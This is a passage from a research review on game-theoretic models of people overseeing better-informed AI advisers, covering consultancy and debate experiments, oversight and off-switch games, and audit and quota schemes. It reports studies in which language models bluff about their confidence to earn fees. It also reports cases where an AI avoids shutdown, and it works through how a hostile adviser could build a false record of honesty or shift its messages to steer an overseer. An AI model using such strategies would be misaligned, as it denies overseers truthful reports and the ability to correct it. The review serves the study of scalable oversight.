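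Both the adviser and the overseer would keep to this arrangement. An adviser who lies about a bad investment gains 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 at once. But honesty earns him 2/3 per round on average and babbling only 1/3, so he then loses 1/3 per round over an expected three further rounds, or 1 in total, which is more than he gained. An overseer who refuses to invest after "don't" gains 1/3 at once and then loses 1/6 per round, or 1/2 in total, so he will invest when the arrangement requires it. If the overseer always used the reports to his own full advantage, however, the adviser would gain 1 by lying and lose only 1/2 afterwards, so the threat of going back to babbling would not keep him honest.

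The overseer loses half of the information gap to the rent. He averages 5/6, halfway between the 2/3 he gets from babbling and the 1 he would get from full information. Kuzmics (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a compromise like this. In a repeated cheap-talk game, some equilibrium gives the overseer his best payoff, but no outcome close to it survives if the players can renegotiate their plans later.

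The players rarely found this arrangement by themselves. The figures in the table come from Wilson and Vespa (2019), *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, and cover each player's last eight relationships, after plenty of practice.

| Conditions | Adviser honest about a bad investment | Overseer invests fully when told to | Full investment when the state is good |
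|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout | 26% | 25% | 28% |
| The same, but the overseer also learns what the adviser would have said in the other state | 32% | 30% | 35% |
| The same, but the overseer can pay the adviser directly | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| The same, but the two can chat before they start | 80% | 83% | 86% |

When players met a new partner every round, advisers were honest about bad investments roughly 17% of the time. With the same partner throughout, the rate was 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In these fixed pairs, 40% of advisers were honest in the first round, and honesty declined in later rounds.

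They did react to each other, however. Advisers who kept the same partner were about 20 percentage points less likely to lie after a round in which the overseer had kept to the pattern. This didn't happen often, because overseers usually invested only part of their money when they heard "invest" and nothing when they heard "don't".

The second row of the table suggests that transparency may not solve the problem. A normal round exposes a lie only when the state is bad. In this version, the overseer could see at the end of every round whether the adviser was following an honest rule, yet behaviour hardly changed. The players already had good evidence about honesty but lacked an agreement about how to share the benefit.

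Wilson and Vespa then let some players chat briefly. Somebody proposed the information-rent arrangement in 77% of the chats, while only 7% mentioned a plan in which the overseer would take the whole gain. Few people mentioned punishments. Two independent readers agreed on what the chat said in 118 relationships where the overseer had at least one good investment to make, and in 102 of these he invested fully in every good round. Proposing the rent raised the chance of such a perfect record by about 50 percentage points. These players had behaved much like everyone else before they could chat, so the chat itself probably caused the difference.

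These rates imply that overseers who could chat closed about a third of their information gap, whereas they would have closed half of it if everyone had kept to the pattern. Overseers who had the same partner but could not chat closed almost none of it. The games averaged four rounds, which is too few to test the results about very patient players or the use of quotas, which need long blocks of rounds.

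Overseers may also misuse the outcomes they see. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, an experiment on reputation, evaluators saw whether an expert's report was correct and then judged the expert. They overreacted to accuracy, treating correct reports as honest and incorrect ones as lies, although an honest expert is sometimes wrong. This mistake helped the evaluators because it left experts with less to gain from misreporting. A large share of reports were truthful even when lying would have paid better.

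### One AI adviser and a judge who lacks the text

AI researchers run closely related experiments, which they call consultancy. One better-informed adviser, the consultant, argues for an answer, and a judge questions him before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who must decide whether to accept a single model's answer is usually in the judge's position.

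The first study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), used questions about stories that the judges could not read. The consultant, a person or an AI model, could read the story and argued for one of two answers. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right in 74% of cases with a human consultant and 80% with an AI consultant, a difference that could be due to chance.

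If judges couldn't check anything the consultants said, theory would predict that they'd be right 50% of the time. A judge learns nothing about the truth from which answer a consultant is assigned, and the consultant wants her to accept that answer whether or not it is right, so he would always send the message that favoured it most. The judges did much better because they could check some of what they were told. Consultants could quote the story, and judges could rely on the quotations being real. Judges could also ask awkward questions and see for themselves whether an answer made sense. Dishonest human consultants often succeeded by keeping the relevant passages from the judge.

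The experiment included no judges without an adviser and none with the full story, so we can only estimate how much of the gap between the two the consultants closed. If judges would be right half the time without an adviser and always right with the full story, the human consultants closed 48% of the gap and the AI consultants 60%. Michael and colleagues cite a separate study in which readers with unlimited time got 89% of the harder questions right. If we use 89% as the upper limit instead of 100%, the shares rise to 62% and 77%.

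These shares are a poor guide to what the advice is worth in other decisions. Suppose the overseer in the deploy game heard only the judges' verdicts. Verdicts that are right 74% of the time would be worth nothing to him, because he can get a payoff of 3/4 from review. Verdicts that are right 80% of the time would gain him 0.05, a fifth of what full knowledge would bring. The advice does worse still under Michael and colleagues' own scoring rule, which rewards well-placed confidence and deducts points for each round of questions. The average judge would have scored higher by tossing a coin at the start than by questioning a human consultant or dealing with the AI models.

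Most later studies use consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy was 74% with consultancy and 84% with human debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judges with weaker language models and also found that debate did better than consultancy. But Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that such a comparison shows only that hearing both sides is better than often hearing just the wrong one.

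In double consultancy, a judge hears both sides without a debate. She reads a speech arguing for each answer, by consultants who never see each other's arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses this method to isolate what rebuttal adds. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it was the strongest of the baselines in that study.

Assigning the answer also removes the choice that interests game theorists, which is what the adviser says in each state. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a consultant may have to defend an answer he would never give, which can make consultancy look worse than it is. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant pick his own answer. Judges followed that choice more often than when a second model argued against it, so the result depended more on whether the consultant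 was right. This helps when the adviser is honest but is dangerous when he is skilled and dishonest. *Confirmation bias* reports that in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made them less accurate.

A better test would measure how much an adviser gains by arguing for the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* proposes such a measure, comparing the judge's response to honest and dishonest arguments. This is much closer to the theory's question, since an adviser who does just as well by lying has no reason to be honest.

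Michael and colleagues' study did not directly measure the judges' starting accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study of debate, did so by testing each judge on the relevant topics before any arguments began. Its human judges were not experts in the subject. A similar test before a consultancy would show how much a single adviser adds to a judge's accuracy.

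None of these consultancy results bears directly on the repeated games, because the judge decides each question separately and the consultant cannot lose future influence by misleading her. He also has no quota to respect and no reason to build a record of honesty to exploit later. His messages are long, so message length rarely limits what the judge can learn, although her time may.

### Language models in the theorists' games

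Another line of work puts language models into sender-receiver games, where the experimenter can state the payoffs exactly. *Information Bargaining* (2025) used 87 such settings. Theorists had already analysed 62 of them, and the researchers used these to check whether each model could reason about the game. Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 passed, and the researchers used those two in their main experiments on long-term persuasion. In these experiments, long-term persuasion behaved much like long-term bargaining. The researchers conclude that the adviser's advantage comes from being the first to propose a rule as well as from what he knows.

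This conclusion agrees with the earlier point that commitment mostly benefits the adviser. But the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the researchers kept only models whose answers already matched published theory, and that theory may have been in the models' training data. Three of the five models tested didn't match the theory, so an overseer can't assume that an AI adviser will behave as an equilibrium predicts.

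*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) has models play both adviser and overseer, in single exchanges and in games with several rounds. It builds on Bayesian persuasion, which assumes that the adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the overseer. A model that writes free text is not bound by such a rule unless the experimenter enforces one, and its wording may influence the overseer in ways that the theory, which considers only beliefs and payoffs, leaves out.

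*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) is closer to cheap talk. It gives a language model the adviser's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, states the model's bias, lets it word its messages freely, and compares its honesty with the equilibrium at each bias. The payoffs are known, but there is only one round, so the model has no reputation to protect, and it has not been trained on the game. If it tells the truth when lying would earn a higher payoff, it may be following habits from its general training, much as some of Cai and Wang's students told the truth to strangers. A model whose training had rewarded it for steering overseers might behave differently.

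## Models of people overseeing AI advisers

Most of the games described so far come from economists, who designed them for human players. AI researchers have also written games in which a person must decide how far to rely on a better-informed AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) places these interactions on a spectrum from principal-agent games, where one party works for another, through signalling games to Bayesian persuasion. The games differ mainly in whether the AI has private information and whether its goals match the person's.

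### An AI that can ask for help

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) start with an AI agent whose behaviour is already fixed and add a simple control layer. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the layer either "plays" (carries it out) or "asks" (refers it to a person). At the same moment, the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and she oversees.

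Both players see the same situation, so a question gives the person control but no new information. In the main version they also share one payoff, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing.

The first theorem covers a wider class, Markov potential games, in which a single shared function gives the amount either player gains or loses by changing their own strategy. Overman and Bayati also assume that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. Then, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose. The AI's gain equals the rise in the shared function, and the person's payoff changes by the same amount plus a remainder that cannot be negative under the assumption.

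This guarantee weakens quickly when interests diverge. If each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ per step, the AI's switch can reduce the person's total reward by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, the loss can be as large as 4.

A second theorem concerns strategies that never lead to an unsafe action. When the players share payoffs, the one of these with the smallest oversight burden is stable, because neither player can reduce that burden alone without giving up safety. Avoiding unsafe actions may still reduce performance, but if each correction reduces it by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε in the same example.

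Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock and the instructions leave out something important. They trained two language models, one to play the AI and one to play the person. At risky points, the AI model learned to ask 99.4% of the time and the person model learned to oversee 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. Two models with the same reward can therefore learn when to involve each other, but the experiment did not include a human overseer.

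### A warning that changes nothing

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps these four choices and the shared payoff, but only the AI knows whether its proposal is safe, and only the person knows how much she minds each outcome.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a failing bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. A clean grab is worth 430 to her on average and a hazardous one −840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Each question from the robot reduces the payoff by 100.

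Based on her prior, she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the grab, so she would allow it even if the robot asked. The robot foresees this and doesn't spend 100 on a question that wouldn't change her decision, even when it knows the bracket will fail. If both understood that the robot asks only about real hazards, she would stop the grab whenever it asked and could expect 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271.

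Here the players babble even though they want the same thing and have no reason to deceive each other, because they have not agreed on what the robot's question means. Tong proves that once they agree, the robot should ask about a hazard whenever it sees more than a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would mind, whatever the prior probability of a hazard. Without that agreement, the operator oversees only if she already puts the probability of a hazard above 34% (430/1270).

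Repetition can solve the problem if the hazard is permanent. After one hazardous grab, the operator will always want to oversee the next, because an accident proves the hazard, and even a normal pick with some later instability, which is twice as likely with a bad bracket, raises her belief in the hazard from 30% to 46%. But learning this way means an average loss of 840. The robot can instead ask at once, even though she will ignore the first question, provided that she treats it as evidence from the next round on.

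Tong's strongest results cover two types of person and two types of proposal, and they depend on the shared payoff. For example, a robot rewarded for every completed grab would never ask, so the operator would learn nothing from its silence.

Shared goals don't guarantee that an AI will defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown under the best joint strategy, even though the person it is helping is perfectly rational. More communication never lowers the payoff the two can expect, but adding a limited communication channel can make the AI defer less often. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it informs its overseer.

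### An AI that earns a fee

In Arghal and colleagues' Confidence Game, a user faces two tasks in turn. She can do each herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or delegate it to an AI for a smaller fee. The AI knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails, so it benefits from her reliance whether or not it can do the work.

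Some AI agents always report honestly, and the rest try to earn as many fees as they can. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is. She learns how a task turns out only if she delegates it.

Agents can't all report honestly in equilibrium. If they did, high confidence would always mean an easy task, and the user would attribute any failure to bad luck, because easy tasks sometimes fail too. A selfish agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

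How often the agent bluffs depends on how much the user already trusts it. If the user would trust it even after a failure, it always claims high confidence. Otherwise, it weighs the current fee against the next one. Suppose hard tasks succeed 15% of the time and one failure would end the user's trust. A bluff then has an 85% chance of losing the agent its next fee, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if the current fee is worth more to it than 85% of the next. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. Once the agent is that patient, extra patience doesn't make it more honest, and in equilibrium the user forgives failures more often.

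Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success on each task, so any false report reflected its incentives and not a misjudgement. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. If half the tasks are hard, each report carries about 0.22 bits of information about whether the task is hard, compared with 1 bit from an honest agent. A low-confidence report nearly always means that the task is hard, but only 64% of high-confidence reports are about easy tasks.

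The pattern also appeared on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chance of being right. Its average confidence was 0.285 higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, and 0.139 higher in the game.

A user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of the gains she could get from an honest agent. Most of that loss (71%) is unrecoverable for any user, because the reports no longer contain the information. Even a user who knew exactly how often the model bluffs would therefore get only about half of the possible gains.

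These calculations used a formula in place of a human user, and the theory covers only two rounds. The modeled user also never delegates a task just to learn about the agent, although doing so would make it harder for the agent to hide failures.

### When the overseer can see something too

In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) vary how much the overseer can find out on its own. Both players are learning programs. The overseer moves around a 10-by-10 grid collecting apples, and the adviser, which sees the whole grid, recommends each move. The adviser may care about apples, diamonds or both.

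Before each episode, the adviser commits to a probability p of recommending the best move for the overseer. Otherwise it recommends the best move for itself. If the overseer could earn U alone, it will accept this arrangement only if p is at least

p_min = (U − V_selfish) / (V_honest − V_selfish)

where V_honest and V_selfish are the overseer's payoffs from always following honest or selfish recommendations. An adviser that wants to give as little honest advice as possible chooses p_min, or 0 if p_min is negative. An overseer who can do better alone therefore gets more honest advice.

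The simulations mostly follow this pattern. The table shows how much of the information gap the adviser closed, using the overseer's payoff with a fully aligned adviser as a stand-in for full information.

| What the adviser wants | Gap closed if the overseer sees about 10% of the grid | Gap closed if it sees about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly apples | 89% | 88% |
| Apples and diamonds equally | 73% | 83% |
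| Mostly diamonds | 43% | 75% |
| Only diamonds | 20% | 56% |

In a second version, the adviser can set a price for its advice, taken as a share of the overseer's earnings. An overseer that saw little kept only 6.3 points per episode when the adviser could charge, compared with 53.7 when advice was free, even though the adviser had exactly the same goals in the task.

Sreenivas and Larson take the adviser's commitment as given. They also assume the adviser can work out the best moves for both players, so their simulations don't show how well an adviser would do if it had to learn the overseer's goals.

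### What the overseer has to know

The general theory usually assumes that the overseer knows the adviser's payoffs. Overman and Bayati can nearly meet this assumption because the designer writes the reward for the control layer. The developer of an ordinary language model knows the training reward, but the trained model may pursue something else. Arghal and colleagues allow for two motives, honesty and fees. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) instead models AI tools that seek the user's approval and are neither aligned nor hostile.

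The difference matters for quotas, because the overseer has to know which false reports would tempt the adviser. If he doesn't, he can still use the defence from zero-sum games if he knows his own payoffs in each state and sees the adviser's moves. This defence limits his losses whatever strategy the adviser uses.

Quotas also require the overseer to know the base rate. Suppose the overseer in the deploy game estimates the share of safe states by auditing past cases. If the true share is 50% and the adviser is otherwise honest, an estimate from 100 audits will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Each point of error in the quota lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.01 per round, so he loses about a fifth of the value of full information. With 10,000 audits, the typical error falls to half a point.

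Past cases are a good guide only if new ones resemble them. A company that starts using its AI system on harder tasks will face a different base rate, perhaps without noticing. The operator in Tong's model doesn't need the base rate once a question has an agreed meaning, but that advantage comes from the shared goal.

Calibration tests and reputations also require somebody to find out what was true. In many uses of AI, this happens rarely or too late. A company that rejects a proposed drug on an AI system's advice may never learn whether the drug would have worked.

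Feedback can also change how people use advice. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Doula and colleagues (2026) with 180 participants. Telling people after each item whether the AI had been right, and scoring their own decisions, roughly halved their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. The study kept the AI's way of reporting fixed, so it doesn't show how an AI would respond to more careful users.

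### Reading time as a narrow channel

A person with one minute to read a report can take in only a limited amount of information, much like a channel with limited capacity. The best codes spread each message over many decisions, but people don't decode reports that way. A human reader will therefore probably learn much less than the maximum given by the capacity theorems.

The results on small vocabularies are closer to practice. An AI that can only play or ask sends at most one bit per decision. If it asks in 5% of cases, it sends at most 0.29 bits per decision on average, however much it knows.

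Overman and Bayati let the person answer as many questions as she likes, but each answer lowers her payoff. If the AI shares her goals, this leads it to save her attention for the cases that matter most, as a fixed limit on her attention would. If their goals differ, an AI that chooses which cases reach her can use her limited time for its own ends.

### Whether the AI cares about later rounds

The overseer's threat to ignore an adviser works only if the adviser wants people to listen later. A language model may not have that goal if it starts each conversation afresh and its training scored each answer separately. In that case, the one-message results apply to each conversation, however many there are.

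The company that sells the model cares about future customers and may train the model to be honest for that reason. The theory then applies to the company's interests rather than the model's, and a customer may know as little about the company's interests as about the model's.

The model in the Confidence Game responded to later rounds when its instructions described them. Once the present fee became important enough, its rate of bluffing on hard tasks rose by 12 to 16 percentage points. This shows that a model can act on a stake in later rounds, but not that deployed models have such a stake.

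### Whether training can supply commitment

A trained model with fixed parameters resembles an adviser who has committed to a rule for what to report. The rule is set before the model receives information about the state, and the overseer can test it on cases where he knows the answer. But the model's reports also depend on its instructions, so whoever writes the instructions can change what it reports.

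In *Truthful AI Advisors*, models given ordinary instructions revealed nearly everything they knew. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium would contain, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the case. Models without extended reasoning almost never did. An overseer who tests a model under one set of instructions therefore learns little about how it will report under another.

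A model that keeps learning from rewards is even less able to commit to a rule for choosing its messages. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, study an adviser that learns by trial and error which messages lead to the actions it prefers. They point out that this adviser can only use cheap talk. When it tries a different message, the overseer can't tell that its rule has changed, so he can't respond to the new rule as he would if the adviser had announced it.

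The overseer also needs some influence over which rule the adviser commits to. In the deploy game, if the adviser commits to the rule that is best for itself, the overseer gets 5/6, no more than he could get without commitment. A developer who trains the model for the overseer's benefit could raise this to 1.

### Many audited decisions, or a single large one

An overseer is well placed to learn from an AI system when the system checks thousands of similar software changes each month and the overseer knows roughly how many are unsafe. Suppose a team also examines a random 5% of the changes in depth. Under the deploy game's payoffs, the AI gains 1 by calling an unsafe change safe. If an audit exposes the lie, the overseer can review everything for a while, which lowers the AI's payoff by 1.5 per round compared with honest reporting.

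Fourteen rounds of review are enough to deter a patient AI, because the expected penalty is 0.05 × 14 × 1.5 = 1.05. The AI then reports honestly, and the overseer gets his full payoff of 1. The results on changing states apply here. Audits also provide a check on the truth of each report, which quotas alone do not.

Even if the overseer threatens to review forever, he deters only an AI that values each round at least 93% as much as the one before. He must also audit important decisions more often. If one change has ten times the usual stakes, the AI gains ten times as much by lying about it, so with the same penalty, the overseer needs a 50% chance of auditing that change to deter the lie.

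The unfavourable case is a single high-stakes decision with an unknown base rate and no later check. For example, a government may have to decide once, on an AI system's advice, whether to connect new control software to a power grid. Only the one-message results apply to such a decision. With the payoffs of the deploy game, the overseer can close at most a third of his information gap, and with a larger conflict of interest the AI may tell him nothing.

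Even that third depends on the base rate. When safe and unsafe states are equally likely, a "safe" message in the best one-message equilibrium is true 75% of the time, just enough for the overseer to deploy. If 70% of states are unsafe, the same message under the same rule is true only 56% of the time. If the overseer can't estimate the base rate, he can count only on the 3/4 he gets from review.

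A record of honest advice on small matters may not help, since a hostile adviser waiting for a large decision would build the same record. The overseer gains more from evidence it can check. Judges who could rely on quotations did much better than chance against a single consultant, and in Sreenivas and Larson's grid, an overseer that could see more for itself also got better advice.

### Trained systems that do not play equilibria

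These conclusions treat the adviser as an equilibrium player, and trained systems often behave differently. *Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight language models in Crawford and Sobel's game. On a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation, their messages scored 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12. The most informative equilibria score 0.53 and 0.18. (These averages leave out one model that often broke the required format.)

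Most messages gave the state plus the bias, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the state. Telling the models to maximise their own payoffs made almost no difference. The equilibrium bound doesn't limit how much current models reveal.

One reply is that the bound still describes what incentives permit. Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the reader subtracts 0.12 from every report. A model could then add 0.24 to the state instead of 0.12, and the reader would choose the action the model wants. Training that rewarded the model for getting the action it wants would favour this change. The reader would eventually notice and subtract more, and the honest-looking language would break down.

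Calvano and colleagues show that this process need not end in an equilibrium. When interests differ, their learning adviser never settles on fixed meanings for its messages. In their simulations, it sends the same message for all high states and nearly reveals the low ones, while constantly switching to messages that used to indicate slightly higher states. Both players earn more than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium.

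The overseer in that model always knows what each message currently means. A person who was slower to notice changes in meaning would tend to choose actions that were too high, and could lose much of this gain. The simulations therefore weaken the claim that reward-driven training must reduce communication to the equilibrium level, but they don't show that a human overseer would keep the extra information.

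The reply is strongest for bounds that don't depend on how the adviser behaves. No adviser can send more information than the channel carries, and the overseer's guarantee in a zero-sum game holds against any strategy. The interval equilibria and the limit of 5/6 in the deploy game do depend on the adviser's behavior, because they describe what can last when each player responds to the other. A present-day model may reveal more than these results allow, but the overseer can't count on that continuing once somebody trains the model to influence his decisions.
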